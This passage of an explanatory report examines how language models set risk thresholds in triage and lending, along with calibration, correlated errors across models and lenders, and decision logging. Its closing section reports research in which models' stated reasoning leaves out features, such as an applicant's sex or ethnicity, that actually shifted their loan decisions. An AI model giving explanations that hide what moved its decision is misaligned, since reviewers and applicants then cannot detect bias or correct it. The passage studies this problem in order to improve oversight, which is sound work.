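Leaving the priority unstated can't be the whole explanation either. When the researchers queried the 18 configurations, including GPT-5-mini, without stating a priority, the recovered cost ratios all leaned moderately or strongly towards safety. Something else in the product or the test must have contributed. The researchers couldn't investigate further because the version tested in January is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

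The form of the question is one possible explanation. The original test offered four levels of urgency, while the new one asked only whether to go to the emergency department. When a change of format altered an answer in the small open models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined, the answer usually moved by one level of urgency, which is enough to turn a referral into a miss. Separating this effect from that of a cost ratio would require testing the same model in both formats with the same stated costs.

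Products can also differ for reasons unrelated to how they balance under-triage against over-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on respiratory questions and found that they under-triaged 4, 8 and 11 of 50 high-risk cases, respectively. Across the full test, all three over-triaged at similar rates, between 5% and 7%, although Grok should have over-triaged less often if its only difference was a higher threshold for escalating cases. A service can't fix that kind of difference by moving a threshold.

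### How far to trust the stated probability

The recovered cost ratio is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities capture all the information it uses in its decisions. If they do, then once the probability is known, the decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. In four diagnostic tasks it did help, so the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models, so the method can be used as an approximation for them.

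A different concern comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), in which models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided separately whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If triage probabilities behave similarly, a close match between probabilities and decisions could be partly due to a readiness to refer that affects both, and the method would wrongly treat that readiness as an estimate of risk combined with a cost. This remains a conjecture for triage because Kumaran studied models' confidence in their own answers, not their estimates of a patient's risk.

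Inferring a model's trade-off from its decisions works much better than asking the model which trade-off it uses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed this method on four diagnostic tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. With minimal reasoning, the cost ratios that GPT-5 reported explained 24% of its decisions, while the inferred ratios explained 82%. With high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%. The comparison favours the inferred ratios because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions, but a service still has little reason to accept a model's own account of its priorities.

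### Stating the costs in the prompt

If a model followed a stated cost ratio exactly, a hospital could set its threshold with one sentence in the prompt. In the triage experiment, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the ratio fairly closely, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, the thresholds of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly moved, however much the stated ratio changed. The Claude models' thresholds moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

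The paper recommends that prompts state priorities in ordinary language, but the prompts it prints are more formal. They assign a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, tell the model that it has training in decision analysis, and instruct it to minimise the expected cost. Giving the model the threshold itself worked about as well. These results don't cover wording such as "err on the side of caution", so a hospital that uses it would need to test it.

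The diagnostic tasks, which used older models, gave less encouraging results. GPT-5 moved away from the requested ratio in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Some of the other shifts undershot or overshot that ratio.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that changing the penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on whether models chose to answer. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer scored 0. Under this scoring, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold rule in another form. With a penalty of 100, it should answer only if it is about 99% sure. The models answered nearly everything at penalties from 0.1 to 100, and adding an instruction to use their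 confidence when deciding made little difference.

Both experiments tested GPT-5-mini, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the conflict. A yes-or-no referral may be easier to adjust than a decision to withhold an answer, particularly if training rewards answering. The triage prompt also spelled out the decision method. Nobody has compared the two designs directly, so a service should treat its own prompt as untested.

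Wang and colleagues also had software make the decision instead of the models, by applying the formula to each model's stated confidence. On the hardest set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average normalised score from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Their stated confidence was too high for the formula to work properly.

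### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. This is different from ranking. If a model halves every probability, it still puts patients in the right order, but a patient with an 18% risk now appears to have 9%. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which sorts N cases into bands by stated probability and averages the gap in each band:

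calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |observed rate − average stated probability|

Here n is the number of cases in a band. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 2% probability of an emergency, and 2% of them have one. It gives another 100 patients a 9% probability, and 29% of them have one. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20, or 2 percentage points. But all of that error is in the group just below the threshold for a 10:1 ratio, so 29 emergencies could fall below the threshold. An assessor should therefore check calibration near the threshold as well as on average.

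Yamin and colleagues found that most models in the triage experiment were poorly calibrated, which also affects what the recovered cost ratios mean. A model with a recovered ratio of 10:1 appears cautious, but if it gives a probability of 5% to patients whose true risk is 20%, it will keep them at home. That decision would be consistent with the model's stated probability but not cautious given the patients' true risk.

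Preference training is one probable cause of poor calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tracked an open Llama model through training and found it markedly overconfident after direct preference optimisation. They think this happens because preference training exaggerates the raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, training can push the model to choose it nearly every time, and this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions. Across several preference-trained models, calibration error ranged from 14% to 20%, and further fine-tuning on questions with known answers cut it to between 2% and 7%.

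Those figures describe the probabilities a model assigns internally to answer letters, not percentages it writes out. The triage experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training caused their miscalibration. Scoring practices may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. This is equivalent to setting λ to 0, and under the rule, a model should then always guess.

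### Choosing a threshold locally

The people who answer for the consequences should set the cost ratio. In a hospital, these would be senior clinicians and managers, preferably with patients involved, and in a bank, the committee responsible for credit policy. Neither the supplier nor whoever writes the prompt should set it. A remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably choose different ratios.

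Clinicians may find it easier to say how many unnecessary visits they would accept to catch one more emergency than to put a cost on a missed one. That number is the cost ratio. They may want a higher ratio for a suspected aortic tear than for a moderate infection. Similarly, a lender's loss varies with the size of the loan. A lender also has to decide whether its $800 figure for a wrong refusal includes everything that matters. If it adds $500 for the harm to the applicant, the threshold rises from 13.8% to 1,300/6,300, or 20.6%.

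Past practice is a poor substitute for this discussion. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) fitted a weight for false alarms to the same credit forecasts in three ways. Using a stated cost ratio of 1:20 gave a weight of 0.05, close to the formula's 1/21. Matching a historical threshold gave 0.56, and matching an intervention rate gave 0.99.

Next, the service needs reviewed cases to find which of the model's probabilities corresponds to the chosen ratio. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past contacts, and its clinicians judge that 50 were emergencies. It asks the model for a probability in each case, tries several thresholds and adds up the errors, with one unnecessary referral as the unit of cost:

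| Threshold on the model's probability | Emergencies missed | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost at 10:1 | Total cost at 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 20 | 170 | 470 |
| 20% | 6 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 10% | 4 | 95 | 135 | 215 |
| 5% | 1 | 190 | 200 | 220 |

At 10:1, the best of these thresholds is 20%, although the formula gives 9%, because the model overstates risk. Moving from 20% to 10% would add 37 referrals, of which only two (about 5%) would be emergencies. At 30:1, finding those two emergencies would justify the other 35 visits. The choice is fragile, since the 20% and 10% thresholds differ by just two missed emergencies. The hospital should check its choice on cases that it didn't use to make it.

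If the hospital searched its records for extra emergencies, it must weight the cases to match its normal mix. Otherwise misses will count too heavily and the threshold will be too low. About half of the cases in the expanded triage set were emergencies, so a threshold fitted to it without weighting would suit few real services.

A lender can do the same with repaid and defaulted loans. But if an overcautious model has refused everyone with an estimated risk above 7.4%, the lender has no repayment records between 7.4% and 13.8%. It could approve a small random sample of applicants in that range. If the risk estimates are right, these loans should make money on average.

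The institution can then apply the threshold in software or ask the model to apply it. Software is the better choice where the decision has a few fixed outcomes and the model gives a usable probability, because the rule is easy to inspect and doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit assessment, works this way. A conventional statistical model estimates the default risk, a second step calibrates it, and a fixed threshold of 0.23 separates predicted defaults from predicted repayments. By the formula, that threshold corresponds to a missed default costing about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm.

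An external threshold works only if the probabilities vary enough to separate cases. In one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 in more than 98% of answers, so a threshold on that rating would separate few of them. If the supplier provides the probabilities of the model's answer tokens, the service can test those instead. Kumaran found that, after calibration, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

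An instruction makes more sense when the model talks to patients directly and has to work the advice into a conversation. The service should then run its reviewed cases with several stated ratios, estimate the ratio implied by the model's decisions each time, and check that it changes as requested. If the implied ratio stays near the model's default, the service needs an external rule or a different model.

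When the supplier releases a new model, the service can keep its chosen cost ratio but has to refit the threshold. It also has to refit the threshold after a change to the prompt or the reasoning level, since Yamin and colleagues found that default priorities shifted with reasoning. New kinds of patients or a recession can also change what a given probability means. Between refits, the service can follow up patients just above and just below the threshold. At a cost ratio of 10:1, about one in eleven of them should have an emergency. If one in four does, the threshold is too high, and the service is missing emergencies it had decided were worth catching.

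## Estimating how errors add up across cases, steps, institutions and time

A lender or health service has to choose a threshold for single decisions, but it also has to estimate what happens when the model makes 100,000 of them, when several steps contribute to one file, when competitors buy the same model, and when this year's decisions become next year's training data. Each estimate depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning they tend to fall on the same cases because the decisions share a cause. Correlation usually leaves the expected number of errors unchanged, but it affects how far the actual total can differ from that number and how many people the errors affect.

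### Many decisions by one model

If a model makes n decisions and gets each one wrong with probability e, the expected number of errors is n × e. The standard deviation of the total is:

standard deviation = √( n · e · (1 − e) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, on the same 0-to-1 scale used for answers to repeated vignettes. With 100,000 decisions and a 5% error rate, the expected total is 5,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 69, so the total will nearly always fall between about 4,860 and 5,140. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 2,180.

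A correlation of only 0.01 can mean that the error rate itself is unstable. If a supplier's updates leave the error rate at 2.8% in half of all years and 7.2% in the other half, the average is still 5% and ρ is about 0.01, but any one year brings either about 2,800 errors or about 7,200. Handling more cases doesn't average this out, because every case in a given year goes through the same version. The growth of GPT-4 Turbo's racial approval gap within three months suggests that such shifts are realistic. A lender can estimate ρ by measuring the error rate in several periods or versions. If s is the standard deviation of those rates, after allowing for sampling error, ρ is roughly s² / (e(1 − e)).

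Errors can be concentrated in one group even when their total is stable. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 qualified applicants are self-employed, and a model wrongly refuses 40% of them but only 1.1% of everyone else. It still makes about 5,000 errors, but 4,000 of them affect the self-employed. The yearly total is as predictable as it would be if errors were independent, because the number of self-employed applicants hardly changes from year to year. The lender will notice the concentration only if it breaks the total down by type of applicant.

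A systematic error can also affect the same person repeatedly. If a triage tool under-triages 5% of contacts independently, a patient who uses it ten times has a 40% chance of at least one under-triage. If the error depends on how a patient describes symptoms, 5% of patients might be under-triaged every time and the rest never. In both cases, 100 patients who each use the tool ten times would have an average of 50 errors between them. In the second case, the same five patients have all the errors, and using the tool again doesn't help them.

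### Several steps in one file

A lending system might read a borrower's accounts, calculate ratios, summarise the file and recommend a decision. If each of these four steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, 7.8% of files contain at least one error (1 − 0.98⁴). If the steps all fail on the same difficult files, only 2% do, and if they never fail on the same file, 8% do. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible number of affected files, but it can still badly underestimate how much is wrong in each one.

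Later steps do worse when an earlier mistake remains in the text they work from. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the error rate at step t:

q(t) ≈ q · (1 + c)^(t − 1)

The error rate for a step with no earlier mistakes is q, and c measures how strongly earlier mistakes raise it. With q at 2% and c at 0.5, the average error rates for the four steps are 2%, 3%, 4.5% and 6.75%. The share of files with at least one error stays at 7.8%, because a file without earlier mistakes still has a 2% risk at each step. But 100 files contain about 16 errors instead of 8, and the recommendation is wrong in nearly 7% of files instead of 2%. The 0.5 is illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate c from data.

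*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes how an error passes through a chain of AI agents. The first agent reports a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source document or any sign of uncertainty, and treats the figure as fact. In a credit file, the mistake would understate the company's gross profit by $8.1 billion and distort every ratio that depends on it. The paper recommends checks between the stages to stop errors from spreading.

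A later step can also correct an earlier one, but language models seem poor at this. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that later stages detected only 1.3% to 21% of upstream errors. When they did revise an answer to a nontrivial problem, the new answer was wrong more than half the time, so they would correct about ten in every 100 errors at best. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), however, reports that structured hand-offs reliably improved accuracy, although chains without clear roles and checks did worse than a single competent model. Most unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan in the first step.

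Experiments disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) tested a small model by inserting wrong numbers into its solutions to school maths problems. An error in the last of four steps cut accuracy by 52%, compared with 15% for one in the second step. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) simulated computation and memory faults in another small model and found that the model was less likely to recover from early faults. The two experiments used different kinds of error, and both effects are plausible in lending. A wrong income figure at the start would affect every later step that uses it, while a mistake in the final recommendation could not be corrected in a later step.

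A lender can find out where a check would help most in its own system by planting errors. It takes, say, 200 correct files, changes the income figure after the first step, and counts how many recommendations change. It then repeats the test at each later step. If first-step errors occur in 2% of files and 60% of them alter the recommendation, that step contributes 1.2 percentage points to the final error rate. If last-step errors are equally common but 90% of them alter the recommendation, that step contributes 1.8 points and is the better place for a check.

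### Several lenders, one model

An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can try another, which limits the harm as long as the second lender makes different mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly deny 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five refuse a given qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, the probability is 1 in 10. The table shows what happens to 100,000 qualified people who each apply to all five.

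| Source of the errors | Wrongful denials | People denied by at least one lender | People denied by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50,000 | about 41,000 | 1 |
| One-tenth from a shared cause | 50,000 | about 38,500 | about 1,000 |
| All from a shared cause | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The middle row matters most in practice, because people can be refused by every lender even if the lenders don't share a whole model. If just a tenth of each lender's errors have a common cause, about a thousand times as many people are refused by every lender as would be if the errors were independent.

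Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the resulting tendency of the same people to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The paper found that sharing training data reliably made this worse. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Two lenders that build on the same foundation model may therefore make fewer of the same mistakes if they adapt it differently.

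The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games run by one vendor, pymetrics, whose models then recommended them or didn't. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. Independent decisions at that rate would reject about 3% of people from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. The comparison is rough because rejection rates varied by position, but after accounting for this, the study still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than expected by chance.

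Few of these applicants were screened by the same model twice, but the different models used the same stored game results, so a shared input was probably enough to correlate the outcomes. To check whether the rejected applicants were unsuitable, the researchers ran a sample of 939 of them through 495 of the vendor's models. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they had, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

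For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. This supports their view that a single vendor produces the extra correlation, but the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and two competent employers who never communicate will often reject the same weak candidate. Some of the extra correlation may therefore reflect sound judgement, and Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether the games predict job performance. The vendor's models were also conventional classifiers, not language models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of lenders.

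### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

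Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

These measures of shared error are flawed because models may agree on a "wrong" answer when the test is at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models missed, and traced some of the agreement to flawed questions. Tests of finished models also can't show whether shared errors come from similar pretraining text, similar preference data or hard questions. Preference training could plausibly contribute. If several suppliers use reward models that favour confident wording,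 like those Fein and colleagues tested, their products may all learn to leave out the same caveats.

Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of asking several models and taking a vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula used earlier for repeated vignettes, the ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

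*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical exam questions on which eight candidate answers agreed from the start. On three standard sets, between 13% and 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest set 79% were. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested. Giving the model retrieved evidence against its answer reversed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. If 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers were wrong, those rates would reverse roughly 19 to 36 wrong answers and 29 to 48 right ones, because right answers are much more common. A reversal is therefore a better reason to send the case to a person than to accept the new answer.

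Shared instructions and forms can also be a common cause of errors. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, Li (2026) had small open models act as borrowers who could borrow more, repay or do nothing. When every borrower in a market saw these options in the same order, markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than those that listed repaying first. The models were borrowers, not lenders, and the market was simulated, but the result suggests that if a software company sells one prompt template to many lenders, they may make similar mistakes even if they use different models.

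### When a shared model does less harm

A shared model can still reduce total harm if it is accurate enough. Suppose the five lenders replace their independent methods, each wrong 10% of the time, with one model that is wrong 4% of the time. Wrongful denials per 100 applicants fall from 50 to 20, but every lender now refuses the same four people. Being shut out everywhere is much worse than having to apply again, so the shared model does less total harm only if refusal by all five lenders is less than 12.5 times as bad as a single refusal (4 × 12.5 = 50).

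Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim that shared models exclude more people. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without a job however the employers rank them. An employer that shares a ranking with a rival can't hire the person the rival has just hired, so it moves down the list. They argue that the same applies to lending, because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt.

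The argument works best for a lender that has a fixed sum to lend and will lower its standard to lend all of it. Many lenders instead approve anyone whose estimated risk is below a threshold, as in the previous section's example. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms give a person more chances of success when the threshold is fixed, but object that this assumes more jobs. That assumption may be realistic in lending, because a bank can often fund another profitable loan. The argument applies even less to triage, since sending one patient home by mistake doesn't get another patient's emergency treated. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

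Economists also disagree about how a shared model affects the quality of decisions. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that it gives more applicants their first choice and makes the number of applications matter less, but selects weaker candidates under ordinary conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that an algorithm can be more accurate for any one user and still lower the overall quality of decisions when everyone adopts it. This can happen because a second copy of an assessment repeats the first one's mistakes without adding the new information an independent assessment would. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the loss is modest in realistic cases. In their simulations, the best arrangement was a single model that averaged many independent assessments, though they admit that building one may be impractical.

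The strongest practical argument for a shared model is that its supplier can correct an error for everyone at once. If the model mistakenly refuses self-employed applicants, one repair fixes it at all five lenders, though a bad update would also reach all five. Somebody first has to find the error, and ordinary improvement may not reach the people whom every system fails. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tracked commercial systems for recognising speech, facial emotion and the sentiment of text. Cases that the competing systems also got wrong made up 27% of each system's possible improvements but only 10% of its actual ones.

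Human decisions aren't independent either. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists were even more likely than image models to all be right or all be wrong on the same image. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. A fair test therefore compares the shared model with the actual decisions of lenders or nurses, not with a hypothetical group whose errors are unrelated.

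A clinician and a model may complement each other, since they often fail for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that fatigue is associated with clinicians' errors, while reordering the same information can change a model's accuracy. But models trained on medical writing may also have learned clinicians' habits of thought. If each misses 10% of emergencies, the share that both miss is 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss exactly the same ones. To measure this share, a hospital has to test both on the same cases, with the clinician judging each one before seeing the model's advice.

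### Errors that leave no record

The objection to shared models that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that such models can stop institutions from learning. If everyone chooses the option with the best record so far, a good option that starts with bad luck may never be tried again. For a lender, that option is a kind of applicant. When groups choose separately, at least one is more likely to try it again.

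If a model estimates the default risk of 1,000 self-employed applicants at 20% when it is really 5%, a lender that refuses anyone above 13.8%, the break-even point in the earlier example, will refuse them all. When the lender retrains the model at the end of the year, the result depends on how it handles these applicants' missing repayment records.

| Treatment of the 1,000 applicants | New records on the self-employed | Estimated risk after retraining |
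|---|---|---|
| Refuse all and leave them out | None | Still about 20% |
| Refuse all and count them as defaults | 1,000 defaults | Close to 100% |
| Approve 100 at random | About 95 repaid, 5 defaulted | About 5% |

If the lender leaves refused applicants out of the training data, it can retrain every year without discovering the mistake. Lending to a random sample of 100 of them is enough to reveal it. If five default, the 95% interval for the default rate is about 2% to 11%, which is below the break-even point. With the same gains and losses per loan as in the earlier example, the lender would lose about $36,000 on the sample if the model's 20% estimate were right. If the true risk is 5%, lending to all 1,000 refused applicants would earn about $510,000 a year.

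A lender tends to correct its model's underestimates of risk. If the model puts a group's risk at 5% when it is 30%, the lender approves the loans, sees the defaults and raises the estimate. Repeated retraining removes many of these underestimates but leaves the overestimates. A growing share of the remaining errors is therefore wrongful denials, which the lender seldom sees.

Studies of conventional credit models confirm that missing records do damage, though they measure it mostly in bad loans. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, found that models trained only on accepted applicants performed worse on the full population. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used rarer data from Monedo, a small-loan company that had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the applicants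 it had accepted in the normal way.

In a simulation where a lender repeatedly retrained on the applicants it had accepted, testing the model on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of its chosen borrowers would default. The true figure was about 21%. On the company's own data, the researchers compared ways of training a new model by the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants it rated safest:

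| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Default rate among those rated safest |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Count them all as defaults | 31.4% |
| Estimate outcomes for a carefully selected few | 22.1% |

Even the best method helped only modestly, recovering about a quarter of the loss in the simulation. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success at evaluating a model. They used existing credit scores to simulate repeatedly which refused applicants would have defaulted, then averaged the model's results across accepted and refused applicants together. This cut the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

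The company's refusals were reasonable on average. It historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so if the samples are comparable, roughly one in six to one in four of those it refused would have repaid. The company had no way to identify these people, and refused applicants as a group were too risky, so most of these refusals weren't wrongful denials. The study shows how unreliable a lender's view of refused applicants can be, but it doesn't show how many of them met the lender's standard.

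A preference-trained model that a bank buys and never changes doesn't learn from the bank's refusals. Those refusals become a problem when the bank fine-tunes the model on its past loans or uses those loans to calibrate the model's probabilities. Even if the bank does neither, it may test the model only on borrowers it accepted and get a result that overstates how well it performs.

In triage, retraining can make an error worse. Suppose patients who describe their symptoms in a certain way have a 16% risk of an emergency, but the model puts it at 8%. If the service counts a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, its threshold for referral is about 9%, so it sends these patients home. Of 1,000 such patients, 160 have an emergency. If 120 of them go to another hospital, the service's records show only 40 emergencies, or 4%. Retraining on those records would lower the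 estimate from 8% to 4%, when it should rise to 16%. The service's records of unnecessary referrals are much more complete, so retraining would correct those errors more readily than missed emergencies.

Linking records with nearby hospitals would recover many of the missing outcomes, which the service's own decision logs don't contain. A cheaper method is to phone a random sample of the patients the tool sent home. Calling 200 of the 1,000 patients should find about 32 emergencies, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 22% for the true risk. The whole interval is above the 9% threshold, so the service would know that it should have referred these patients.

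## Keeping decision logs and finding the errors in them

A lender or health service can learn from repayment records and follow-up calls that a decision was wrong. To find out why, staff need a decision log that records each case completely enough for them to rerun it and judge the result. Even a complete log can contain errors that nobody notices for years, because it has too many entries to read and many lack an outcome. The model's stated reasoning may also leave out what influenced the decision, and a second model that checks the log may make the same mistakes as the first.

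### What to record

| Part of the log | What it should contain | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every form field, document and message, in the order the model received them, plus anything the software looked up | Reviewers can't tell a misreading from a missing fact |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including any stated cost ratio | A change of wording looks like a change in the applicants |
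| Model and settings | Exact version, reasoning level, randomness settings and decision threshold | A rerun tests a different system |
| Output | The decision, any probability, every question the model asked and every refusal to answer | Unasked questions and unanswered cases disappear |
| Stated reasoning | The explanation shown to staff and the model's longer thinking text | Reviewers see only the shorter, tidier account |
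| Human action | Who saw the output, when, and what they changed | Nobody can separate the model's errors from the reviewer's |
| Outcome | Repayment, diagnosis or later admission, or a note that nobody has checked | Unchecked cases count as successes |

If several AI agents share the work, the log also needs to include the text each one passed to the next. Otherwise, nobody can find the step that introduced an error in a borrower's recorded income.

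The settings matter because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Arcuschin and colleagues list the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is), the random seed and the maximum answer length for their loan experiment. They also note that OpenAI's reasoning models accept only one temperature, so a lender using them can't turn the randomness down. Such a lender should rerun a disputed case several times and count how often each decision comes up.

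Even with a log, a buyer can't rerun cases on a model that the supplier has withdrawn, such as the January version of ChatGPT Health. The buyer can prepare by running a fixed set of logged cases on the old and new versions while it still has access to both.

### Too many cases to read

Suppose a lender's model handles 100,000 applications a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong, or 100 in total. If e is the error rate and a reviewer reads n cases at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

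P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

That is 26% for 300 cases and 95% for 3,000. At ten minutes a case, reading 3,000 takes 500 hours. Finding no errors in 300 cases is weak reassurance, because by the 3/n rule for missed emergencies, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 errors a year.

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only half, the chance of finding an error among 3,000 cases falls from 95% to 78%, and the upper limit after 300 apparently clean cases rises from 1% to 2%. The lender can estimate the reviewer's detection rate by mixing in cases it already knows are wrong. These should be real past mistakes, since an invented one, such as an income with an extra zero, may be much easier to spot.

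### Entries without an outcome

In the log, a wrongful loan denial looks like any other denial, with an application, a refusal, a plausible reason and no repayments. A reviewer can sometimes still recognise the mistake. If the lender's standard is that debt payments must stay below 40% of income, and the applicant's were 31%, the refusal was wrong whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If the standard is an estimated default risk, the reviewer needs repayment data on similar borrowers to tell whether the estimate was too high.

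Triage logs may also lack the decisive fact. The record of the woman with a sudden headache doesn't show that her pain peaked within seconds, because the tool didn't include that question. A clinician reading the record could notice the omission, but only a later diagnosis would show that it mattered for her.

The outcome field should therefore record whether anyone followed up the case. If 950 of 1,000 patients sent home have no recorded return visit, a service that counts those 950 as safe will report a 95% success rate. But if it followed up only 200 of the 1,000, it does not know what happened to the other 800.

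### Reasons that leave out what moved the decision

The stated reasoning would make reviewing much easier if it always named whatever changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues designed their experiment to find features for which it doesn't, which they call unverbalised biases. A feature has to meet two conditions. Changing it must shift decisions more in one direction than the other, by McNemar's test with the stricter threshold for testing many features. The model must also seldom cite the feature as a reason in the pairs whose decisions split:

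split pairs in which the model cites the feature / all split pairs ≤ 0.30

Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

The researchers used 2,500 synthetic loan applications based on a public dataset. Each was a short letter giving the applicant's job, income, credit score, debts and reason for borrowing. Seven models played the part of a loan officer, reasoned step by step and approved or rejected each application. Another model had proposed 256 features that might affect these decisions. After the researchers removed duplicates and features they couldn't change cleanly, 152 remained.

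The table shows the rise in approvals, in percentage points, for applications with each feature. It includes only significant effects that the model seldom cited. Where the researchers tested several versions of a feature, the table gives the largest effect.

| Model | Woman | Ethnic minority | Minority religion | Fluent English | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.3 |
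| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | – | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | – | – | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 | – | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 2.2 | 2.2 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 6.0 | 3.7 | – | – |

A dash often means that the model cited the feature too often to qualify, so it doesn't show that the feature had no effect. Grok mentioned applicants' backgrounds unusually often, and in loan decisions it sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a statement counts as citing the background, but a reviewer still couldn't tell whether the background had affected the decision.

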